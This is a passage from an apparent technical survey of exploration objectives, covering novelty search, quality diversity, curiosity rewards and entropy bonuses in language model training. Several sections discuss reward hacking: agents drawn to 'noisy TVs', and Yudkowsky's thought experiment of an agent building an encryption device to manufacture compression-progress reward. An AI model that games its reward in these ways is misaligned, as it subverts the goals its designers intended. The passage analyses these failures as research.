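Lehman and Stanley had expected this. Inside a closed maze, a robot that can't steer round walls keeps ending up in the same few corners, so the easiest way to reach somewhere new is to learn to steer. Outside the maze, a robot can earn novelty indefinitely by setting off in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about mazes.

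The size of the reward makes the problem worse. Suppose the unvisited spots left in the maze are about 5 units from the nearest stopping places. With squared distances, a robot that reaches one scores about 25, while a robot that stops in the open, 50 units from all the others, scores 2,500. If both appear in the same generation, the second is much more likely to reproduce. This explanation fits the results well, but Lehman and Stanley report only how often the search succeeded, not where the robots went in these runs, so the wandering is an inference.

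Gomes and colleagues used six mazes, including an open one, and calculated how much of the space in each was irrelevant, meaning that a robot could reach the goal without crossing it. The share was about 30 per cent in their version of the hard maze. It was 99.5 per cent in the open maze, even though a robot moving at most 2 units per step for 500 steps can't get more than 1,000 units from its start.

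This is the simplest form of under-constraining. The search worked only because of the outer walls, which nobody had written into the objective. It may even have scored higher on novelty without them, since the open ground offered far more novelty than the maze. In a simulation, this failure only wastes computing time, because an empty field contains nothing that a wandering robot could damage.

### Adding a test that candidates must pass

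In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley compensated for the missing wall with a rule. In minimal criteria novelty search, a candidate that passes a test receives its usual novelty score. One that fails scores zero and can reproduce only if no candidate in the population passes. They took the idea from biology, where every successful organism has met the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, and evolution has found a vast number of ways to meet them.

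In the open maze, a natural criterion would require the robot to end its run inside the maze. A robot that ended outside would then receive no reward, however new its final position. A robot that never moves would meet the criterion, so the search would have plenty of candidates to choose from at the start.

Unlike a task score, a minimal criterion gives a robot no extra credit for exceeding the threshold. Requiring the robot to stop inside the maze rules out the empty field outside, but leaves the robot free to go anywhere else, including away from the goal. A reward for closeness to the goal would lead it into dead ends.

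Lehman and Stanley tested minimal criteria novelty search in two maze navigation experiments with very large spaces of possible behaviour. In both, it evolved solutions more consistently than novelty search alone or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. These results show that a well-chosen criterion can help, but not how easy it is to choose one.

### When the test is too hard

A minimal criterion can be so strict that no early candidate meets it. All the candidates then score zero, and selection can't favor any of them. The search becomes effectively random, like the random scoring that solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs.

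Suppose one untrained network in 10,000 meets the minimal criterion and the population has 250 robots. The search will take about 40 generations on average to find a robot that passes, and until then it can progress only by luck. That robot will be the only one allowed to reproduce, so the whole next generation will descend from it and the population will lose most of its variety. If one network in ten met the criterion instead, the first generation would have about 25 possible parents.

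A minimal criterion can also exclude a step that the solution requires, even if many candidates meet it. For example, a designer might reasonably require each robot to stop closer to the goal than it started. In the hard maze, this would rule out the detour that leads to the goal. Choosing a safe criterion therefore takes some knowledge of what solutions look like, and novelty search was attractive partly because it seemed to need little such knowledge.

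One way round the first problem is to start with a candidate that already passes, but the designer then has to evolve that candidate separately. Another is to keep two populations, an approach that Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius studied in *Constrained Novelty Search* for generating game content, where a level that nobody can play is useless however original it is. Candidates that satisfy the constraint are selected for novelty, and those that fail it are selected for how close they come to satisfying it, so the search has a direction even before anything passes. This requires a measure of how badly a candidate fails, which can mislead the search as any other task score can.

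### Tightening the test over time

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, proposed starting with a test that everyone passes and making it stricter as the population improves. Their method, progressive minimal criteria novelty search, uses a minimum task score as the criterion. The threshold begins at the lowest possible score. In each generation the program looks up a chosen percentile of the population's task scores, such as the median, and moves the threshold part of the way towards it:

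new threshold = old threshold + S · max(0, percentile − old threshold)

S is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the threshold rises. If S is 0.25 and the median score stays at 40, the threshold rises from 0 to 10, then to 17.5, and so on towards 40. It never falls, even after a generation with low scores. Because the threshold moves towards scores that the population has already achieved, enough candidates normally score above it.

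In two swarm robotics tasks, Gomes and colleagues found that this method did better than novelty search alone, fitness alone, and a weighted sum of the two. The population kept exploring widely while it improved.

Gomes and colleagues got a different result in a maze comparison published a year later. Across six mazes, the progressive criterion had no significant advantage over plain novelty search in finding the goal. It did better in the two least misleading mazes but worse in the most misleading ones, including the hard maze.

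The threshold itself probably explains this. Suppose a dead end beside the goal scores 80, and the only real route leads through places that score 30. If most of the robots have gathered in the dead end, the median is 80. With S at 0.25, the threshold rises from 0 to 20 and then to 35. From then on, every robot that stops on the real route scores zero, however novel its stopping place. The method avoids an impossible first test, but it makes the test depend on progress towards the goal, and a search that depends on such progress is easy to mislead. A progressive criterion based on something else, such as staying upright or within bounds, would not have this fault.

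### Letting agents and mazes test each other

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) removed the need for a designer to set the difficulty by evolving a population of agents alongside a population of mazes. An agent may reproduce if it can solve mazes, and a maze may reproduce if agents can solve it. The method does not use a novelty score, an archive or a description of behaviour.

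Neither population can move far ahead of the other. A maze too difficult for every current agent leaves no descendants, so the mazes can become more complex only as fast as some agents become able to solve them. An agent can't rely on one old maze forever, because the mazes keep changing. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and a similarly broad range of agents that could solve them.

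Brant and Stanley present this as a step towards genuinely open-ended search. The process can only start if some of the first agents can solve some of the first mazes. The criterion guarantees that every surviving maze is solvable, but it does not steer the search towards mazes that anyone would find useful or interesting. Later systems that generate their own training tasks use similar criteria.

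### Weighing novelty against the task

Instead of a test, a designer can use a weight. Cuccu and Gomez, in *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), scored each candidate by a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) · task score + w · novelty

Before adding novelty and the task score, the program rescales each so that the lowest value in the current population becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This stops novelty from outgrowing the task score, because the most novel candidate gets 1 whether it is 50 units from its neighbours or 5,000. In an open space, however, one robot far outside the maze can push the rescaled novelty of every robot inside close to 0. If its novelty is 2,500 and theirs is about 25, theirs all become 0.01 or less. Novelty then hardly distinguishes between the robots inside, and their ranking depends almost entirely on the task score.

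On Tartarus, a misleading block-pushing problem, Cuccu and Gomez got their best results with w at 0.8, and good ones between 0.4 and 0.9. The sum found better solutions than either of its parts alone. In the six mazes, Gomes and colleagues found that equal weights were among the best methods, while a weight of 0.75 on novelty did significantly worse and was little better than novelty alone. They conclude that the best weight may depend on the task, which means a designer has to find it by trial and error.

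A weighted sum can also overlook useful compromises. Consider three robots:

| Robot | Task score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| In a dead end near the goal | 1 | 0 |
| On the route to the goal | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Far outside the maze | 0 | 1 |

At equal weights, the robot on the route scores 0.45 and the other two score 0.5. The robot outside leads with 0.75 when the weight on novelty is 0.75, and the robot in the dead end leads with 0.75 when that weight is 0.25. The robot on the route doesn't rank first at any weight, although it is the one a designer would want to keep.

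Multi-objective selection avoids this by comparing the scores separately. It prefers one candidate to another only if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one. None of the three robots beats another by this rule, so all three remain candidates for selection. In the experiments, this method found the goal about as often as equal weights did, but it explored more evenly, almost as evenly as novelty search alone. Gomes and colleagues still consider the weighted sum useful because it is simple and works with almost any evolutionary algorithm, but they advise caution when tasks are complex or the space of behaviours is vast.

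### Keeping the best of every kind

Both ways of combining the scores compare each candidate's task score with those of the whole population. *Quality Diversity* (2016) objects that this concentrates the search on whichever region has the highest scores. If the best walking robots all have four legs, a promising two-legged robot will lose to them before it learns to walk well.

Quality-diversity methods divide the space of behaviours into niches and look for the best candidate in each, so candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. A run produces a collection of different solutions rather than a single best one.

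The best-known version, MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, divides the space into a grid of cells fixed in advance. The program picks a stored candidate, changes it slightly, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the new candidate if that cell is empty, or replaces the cell's current candidate if the new one scores higher. A weak candidate can therefore survive as long as it is the best in its cell, and its descendants may be useful in other cells.

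Researchers have used the method to give a robot a set of walking styles, so that it can switch styles if its body is damaged. Others have used it to produce varied images that fool image-recognition networks. In both cases the variety was valuable in itself, whereas in the maze experiments it was only a means of reaching the goal.

*Quality Diversity* warns that the choice of niches affects how well the search works. In a maze, dividing robots by where they stop helps because a search that fills every cell must eventually reach the goal. Dividing walking robots by their number of legs doesn't help in this way, because trying a new number of legs does not in itself lead to better walking. All the pressure to improve then has to come from competition within each niche. When the mazes were difficult enough, a poor choice of niches could prevent the search from finding the best solutions. As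 a remedy, the paper tests driving the search with several descriptions of behaviour at once.

### What a fixed grid gives up

A grid also limits what the search can be rewarded for. A grid with 10 rows and 10 columns has 100 cells, and once they are all full, the search can gain only by replacing a cell's occupant with a better one. If the task score can't exceed 1, the total across all cells can't exceed 100. Because the list of kinds is fixed and the score has a maximum, the objective is no longer open-ended in the sense of always rewarding something new.

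In the open maze, a grid that covers only the maze would keep the search from rewarding robots that stop outside, because they would belong to no cell. Unlike a minimal criterion, the grid needs no separate test to exclude them. However, it does not limit how a robot reaches a cell, so it does not prevent harm done on the way.

The drawback is that the designer must decide beforehand which features the grid measures. If a robot does something new that the grid does not measure, the program puts it in a cell with ordinary robots and discards it unless its task score is higher than theirs. Measuring more features soon becomes impractical. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells, four need 10,000 and ten need 10 billion.

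This matters less when the designer already knows what to look for. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search found the goal at nearly its usual speed with a grid of only 64 squares, which suggests that little is lost in that setting. The loss is greater in open-ended discovery, because a designer can't define a cell for a kind of thing nobody has thought of.

Novelty search with local competition, an earlier quality-diversity method, rewards candidates for being far from their neighbours and for outperforming them. It doesn't use the grid, so new niches can appear wherever the search goes, including kinds the designer did not foresee. However, it also restores the reward for wandering out of an open maze.

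## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning agents

Novelty search scores a robot once, at the end of its run. A curiosity reward instead pays a reinforcement learning agent at every step, which helps when the task pays nothing until the agent has finished it. If the only reward in a large maze is one point at the exit, an agent that moves at random may never earn it, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for exploring, to the extrinsic reward from the task:

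total reward = extrinsic reward + w · intrinsic reward

### Prediction error as a reward

One common design gives the agent a model that predicts its next observation from its current one and the action it takes. The intrinsic reward is the error of that prediction:

intrinsic reward = |f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)|²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, f is the model, and φ is a network that condenses an image into a short list of features. Without φ, small irrelevant details in the image can dominate the error. The model keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so familiar places become predictable and stop yielding reward, and the agent has to go elsewhere to earn more.

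In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents never saw the game score, yet with the better of two kinds of features, they outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games to lead players from one new thing to the next. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball knocks out leaves a more complicated pattern behind, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product.

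The agents also learned to avoid dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In Kaboom, by contrast, the screen flashes bright colours in quick succession when the player dies, and *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that a prediction-error reward was high at those moments. When Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours.

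### Why noise never stops paying

When an agent's reward is its model's squared prediction error, random noise keeps producing reward because the model can't learn to predict it. Suppose a screen shows 200 dots, each 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The best prediction for each dot is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per dot and 50 for the whole screen, however long the model trains. A corridor that the agent knows well gives a reward of 0, so an agent that maximises this reward will stay in front of the screen forever.

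The same holds if the reward is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the expected reward is then the entropy of the next observation. A television that jumps at random between 1,024 equally likely pictures gives the agent 10 bits of reward per jump, as much on the thousandth jump as on the first. Prediction error has the same moving baseline as novelty search for anything the agent can learn to predict, but noise stays equally rewarding.

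Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or a hidden part of the environment can have the same effect as true randomness, because all that matters is whether this particular agent can predict what comes next.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates it to 1991, almost as soon as prediction-error curiosity appeared. Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they tested for it in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning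 became drastically slower with both kinds of features they tried, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

The television therefore delayed the agents for a long time but did not trap them permanently. Once they had found the goal, the task reward could compete with the television, whereas a purely curious agent would have had no reason to leave.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures this more cleanly, in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same pattern of 200 values, and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. With Schmidhuber's first version of curiosity, from 1991, the model's average error on the predictable cells was still 7.1 after 35,000 steps. A model that has learned all it can about pure noise has an error of 7.07 (the square root of 50), so the agent had learned practically nothing about the predictable half of the grid.

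### Rewards that noise does not earn

An early fix was to switch to inverse dynamics features, which come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Things the agent can't influence don't help with this task, so the features leave out ordinary background noise. The fix fails when the agent can change a television's picture with a remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues used these features in one of their television tests.

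Random network distillation, or RND, which Burda and others also published in 2018, removes the prediction of the future altogether. It uses two networks that both look at the current observation. One has random settings that never change, and the other trains to reproduce the output of the first:

intrinsic reward = |f(x) − f̂(x)|²

The fixed network f always gives the same output for the same picture, so the trained network f̂ can learn that output exactly. The agent's reward is the error in f̂'s prediction, which is large for unfamiliar pictures and almost zero for familiar ones. Even if a television switches unpredictably between twenty pictures, f̂ soon learns the outputs for all twenty and the reward disappears.

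This repair fails if the pictures never repeat. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a television that shows an infinite series of new images, which could keep an agent watching forever even if a few preset images would not. Static on a real screen comes close to this, since the same pattern of dots almost never recurs.

*BAMDP Shaping* treats watching television as reward hacking and proposes paying the agent only for changes in its prediction error. If Φ is the error at each moment and γ is the discount, the factor by which the agent values a reward less for each step it has to wait, then

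intrinsic reward = γ · Φ(next) − Φ(now)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the error is 7 in front of the television and 2 everywhere else. Turning to the screen gives a reward of 4.93. Each further step there gives −0.07, and the discounted sum of those later rewards is −6.93, for a total of −2. Never looking at the screen gives −0.02 per step, which also comes to a discounted total of −2. Because the totals are equal, the television can attract the agent for a while during training, but the reward can't make watching it the best policy. The drawback is that the reward can't make any other kind of exploring the best policy either.

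Another approach rewards improvement in the model's predictions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train an extra network to estimate how large the prediction error would have been before the model's latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale, so halving the squared error gives a reward of about 0.69. Noise gives no reward on average, because the model predicts it as badly after the update as before. A corridor that the agent has fully learned gives no reward either.

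Hou and colleagues tested this in a simulated car task. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version of the task, the agent could choose an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings.

| Intrinsic reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5 | 67.0 |
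| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error on inverse dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced exploration the least when agents were rewarded for improvement, but without noise these agents explored less than those using several other methods. With noise, the lead over rewarding disagreement among models was well within the spread of the five runs. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents rewarded for improvement visited the most states both with a wall of random pixels (1,434) and with an action that produced random pictures (1,340). Another method was slightly ahead in the plain maze.

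*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* computes the reward by subtracting an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that this reward took about 400 training steps to fall to zero and favoured random images until then. Their own reward took about 150 steps and treated predictable and random images alike. *Curiosity-Critic* also rewards improvement in prediction, accumulated over training.

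Rewarding improvement makes the objective less open-ended, because the reward runs out in an environment with a limited amount to learn. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward declined as Hou and colleagues' agent exhausted the rooms it knew, then jumped when the agent entered a new area after about 20 million steps. However, an agent that can create new things to learn could keep receiving the reward indefinitely.

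### Compression progress and the encryption objection

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the idea of improvement its most general form. An observer with limited computing power stores everything it has sensed and tries to compress it. Data become interesting when the observer finds a regularity that lets it store them in less space, and the reward is the saving:

reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length under the new one

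A million random bits still take up a million bits after any amount of study, so the observer gets no reward. If the bits alternate between 0 and 1, the observer gets a reward of nearly a million once, on noticing the pattern, and nothing afterwards. Schmidhuber argues that one drive, to seek this reward, explains infants' curiosity, mathematics, music and jokes. He later proposed it as a goal for advanced AI, expecting such a system to do science and make art.

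Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, objected that an agent could earn far more reward by manufacturing secrets. It would build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of bits with a random key and sends the result to the agent's sensors. The encrypted stream looks like noise, so the agent has to store it in full until the device reveals the key.

If the stream is a million bits long, the key is 256 bits and the decryption instructions take 5,000 bits, revealing the key saves about 995,000 bits. The device can then choose another key and start again. No source of data could produce a much larger reward, because an agent can't save more bits than it has received. Discovering a law of physics is rewarded only once, and only for the part of the agent's history that the law helps to compress. The device is a television that appears to show noise until the key arrives,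 and it still produces large rewards under a measure that was supposed to make televisions worthless to the agent.

The objection needs several assumptions:

- The agent can build such a device and plans far enough ahead to see that it would pay. A learning rule that improves its behaviour in small steps might never discover it.
- The agent can't break the encryption or learn the key early, which is why the device has to choose the key itself. A compressor with unlimited computing power would find the short description straight away, but it would never make progress on anything else either. The reward needs a limited observer, and the trick exploits the same limits.
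- A bit saved counts the same whatever produced it, and the reward for further savings doesn't diminish.
- Nothing else in the objective outweighs the gain.

Each assumption suggests a reply. One is that curiosity was only ever meant to accompany a task reward, and a weight or constraint can limit its influence. That is true of present agents, but it gives up compression progress as a complete goal. Another is to reward only regularities that also help with data from elsewhere. A law of physics would pass this test, but a key would not, since it decrypts only one stream. However, the agent could then create a family of puzzles with a shared hidden rule, and the designer would have to specify which data count as "elsewhere". Excluding everything the agent has made would also exclude its experiments and its art.

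No agent has done anything like this, so the objection remains a thought experiment, as the noisy television was until Burda and colleagues built one. But its wider point doesn't depend on encryption. People who propose a goal tend to list attractive ways of scoring well on it, such as science and art, while a strong optimiser will look for the way that scores highest. Schmidhuber's examples show that science earns some reward, but they don't show that it earns the most.

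### Curiosity only where the task does not suffer

When an agent also has a task, the practical difficulty is setting the weight on the curiosity reward. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small map that has the task reward at the top and a corridor along the bottom, where dots move to random places every round. The dots always look new, so an agent with a fixed weight on RND explored the corridor and did worse than an agent with no curiosity reward.

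They then compared the two kinds of agent on 61 Atari games. In a randomly chosen pair of runs on the same game, the curious agent beat the one without curiosity 49 per cent of the time. Curiosity was decisive in a few games and harmful in others, and nobody knows in advance whether it will help or hurt in a new task.

Their remedy is a constraint. The agent maximises the sum of task reward and curiosity, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task alone:

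maximise J(task + curiosity), subject to J(task) = the highest achievable J(task)

J is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Nobody knows the highest achievable task reward, so the algorithm trains two policies side by side. The mixed policy pursues both rewards, and the task policy serves as a running estimate of what the agent could earn without curiosity. A Lagrange multiplier α turns the constraint into a price, and the mixed policy then maximises

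(1 + α) · task reward + curiosity reward

After each round of training the mixed policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

α ← α − β · [J(task) of the mixed policy − J(task) of the task policy]

Suppose α is 0.5 and the step size β is 0.1. If the mixed policy earns 2 points less than the task policy, α rises to 0.7, and the weight of curiosity relative to the task, 1/(1 + α), falls from 0.67 to 0.59. If the mixed policy earns 2 points more, α falls to 0.3 and the relative weight rises to 0.77. When neither policy has found task reward, the difference is zero and curiosity alone guides the search. On the map with the moving dots, α fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

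Running both policies at every step would take twice as much data, so the algorithm estimates one policy's reward from the other's experience. This works only while the two policies behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how far apart they can move in each update.

Across the 61 games, the constrained agent beat the agent without curiosity 65 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 62 to 67. Chen and colleagues used the same starting value of α and the same step size in every game. The average scores in some of the games show what the 65 per cent is made of:

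| Game | Task reward only | RND, fixed weight | RND, fixed weight, rescaled task reward | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |

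Without a curiosity reward, the agent scores almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. If the curiosity reward has a fixed weight, the agent loses most of its score in James Bond and Elevator Action. The constrained agent avoids both failures, but it also rescales the task reward, and in James Bond rescaling alone recovers the lost score. Rescaling alone does not recover it in Elevator Action, where the constraint makes most of the difference. In Gopher, plain RND scores far higher than every other method in the table.

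Chen and colleagues also searched for a good fixed weight, testing five in each of six games. The weights ranged from values that made curiosity tiny beside the task reward to values that made it far larger. No weight helped consistently. Making the two rewards about equal in size greatly improved performance in James Bond but harmed it in Yars' Revenge. Although James Bond is considered easy to explore, a weight that made curiosity larger than the task reward did better there than a very low one. Reducing the weight on a fixed schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but the constrained agent still beat that method 59 per cent of the time. In some games, such as Carnival, the agent needed more curiosity near the end of training.

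A KL penalty that keeps the mixed policy close to the task policy was not an effective substitute for requiring equal task reward. With the penalty alone, the agent scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, and its median score in the 30 games where RND normally helps was no better than with no curiosity. The penalty over-constrains the agent when the task policy has found no reward, because it keeps the mixed policy close to that policy.

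For those 30 games, Chen and colleagues report that the constrained agent averaged 436 times the score without curiosity, against 385 times for plain RND. Montezuma's Revenge accounts for almost all of both averages, because the score without curiosity is so close to zero there that any success is thousands of times higher. The median is slightly lower for the constrained agent, at 1.13 against 1.22 for plain RND. So the constraint prevents losses in games where curiosity is a distraction, but it may slightly reduce the gains where curiosity helps.

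The method was also less consistent with prediction-error curiosity than with RND. It did poorly in the racing game Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the method's inability to switch curiosity off completely. It cannot do so because 1/(1 + α) shrinks as α grows but never reaches zero.

### Why trying everything ends in destruction or incapacity

The constraint protects only the task score, and an agent that makes a fatal mistake in an Atari game can start again. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and found that meeting a seemingly modest standard of performance is fatal to the agent.

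The standard is asymptotic optimality. At each step, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment may follow any rule that a computer could calculate, including rules that change over time. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

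The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if the agent stops getting recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count that inability as incapacity for an advanced agent in the real world, because even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm.

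The proof first shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only seven times in one such kind of situation. A second environment could be identical except that the eighth attempt leads to maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes an eighth attempt, it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second, it repeatedly passes up maximal reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the requirement that it be asymptotically optimal in every environment.

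One of those plans is destructive. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only by losing access to the plan.

One of the three authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to resolve such questions.

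The theorem applies even to agents with a limited incentive to explore. BayesExp and Inq, two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, explore to gain information, and they start with only a finite amount to gain. They explore less and less often but never stop for good. Thompson sampling, which had trouble with an endless row of switches, is also asymptotically optimal in a weaker, average sense, and a slightly weaker version of the theorem covers it.

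The result gives no timetable, so the destruction might lie further off than anyone cares about. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, however unlikely. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can reasonably stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts out thinking these two possibilities equally likely, and discounts each later step by a further 10 per cent. Trying the risky action once at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it always will is 102/103, and trying it again would have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent sensibly gives up and accepts that it may be wrong.

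### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it acts to maximize the reward it expects.

They prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, as long as it doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages. The first result holds because there is only a finite amount to learn, and an agent that kept handing over control with more than some fixed probability would gain infinite information. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but must be someone who won't cause the disaster in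 question.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells with some reward dispensers. About a fifth of the cells held traps, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided every trap but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it scored higher than the mentor and higher than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured Mentee, since this mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger.

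The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover something good that its mentor would never try. It also covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and end up in a disaster that the mentor would have avoided. Cohen and colleagues do not claim an overall guarantee of safety.

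## Entropy and diversity rewards in language model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one from this distribution. The distribution's entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and almost zero when one token has nearly all the probability.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually improve it with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a checker scores each finished answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For open questions, the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human ratings. This training generally makes answers better but less varied. Once the model stops trying unusual approaches, training can't reinforce the ones that would work, and people who ask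 the model for ideas keep getting the same few.

### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model's choices

GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

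Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out what such updates do to entropy. In a simplified model where every option has its own adjustable score, one form of the update gives

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here η is the learning step size, π(a) is the probability of option a, and A(a) is its advantage. When the more probable options also have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

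Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 80 per cent of the time and with a diagram 20 per cent of the time, and only algebra leads to the right answer. The average reward is 0.8, so algebra has an advantage of 0.2 and the diagram has an advantage of −0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.22, and entropy falls. If only the diagram works, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises, because training is making a rare choice more common. Once the diagram has become the more common choice, further reward for it lowers entropy again.

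Training usually starts in the first situation because a pretrained model already tends to favour approaches that work. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed positive throughout the run and was largest on easy problems.

### Paying the model to stay undecided

An entropy bonus adds the entropy of the model's choices to its reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) writes it as

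reward with bonus = r + α · H(π)

where α is the weight, also called the temperature. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed 16.6 bits, but a model reaches that maximum by writing gibberish.

Cui and colleagues tried four fixed weights for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect and entropy still collapsed. At 0.01, entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better on the test problems than without the bonus.

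The usable range of the entropy weight α can be narrow. With entropy in natural-logarithm units, the policy that maximises expected reward plus α times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(reward/α). Suppose that, in a single choice, one token earns a reward of 1 and 100,000 others earn nothing. At α = 0.05 the model picks the good token 99.98 per cent of the time, at 0.1 it picks it 18 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 about once in 700 choices. At the two higher values, each useless token is still unlikely, but the 100,000 together have most of the probability.

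A low weight has the opposite fault of concentrating probability on the best token, even when another is almost as good. If two tokens earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better one is 7 times as likely as the other at α = 0.05 and 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.01. These values of α aren't comparable with the weights Cui and colleagues tested, because a real model gets its reward only after choosing hundreds of tokens and already prefers some tokens to others when this training starts.

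Capping the bonus can also keep it from dominating training. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that link the steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its own work. It therefore adds an entropy term to the advantage, but clips the term so that it cannot reverse the direction of training. It also treats entropy as a constant, so training does not directly push the model to increase it.

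### A target entropy with a self-adjusting weight

The idea of setting the amount of entropy instead of its weight comes from soft actor-critic, a general reinforcement learning algorithm. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that the best entropy depends on the size of the rewards, and that entropy varies unpredictably between tasks and during training as the policy improves, so a weight that suits one task or stage of training may not suit another.

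The algorithm replaces the bonus with a constraint, which *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) writes as

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], subject to E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)] ≥ H₀ at every step t

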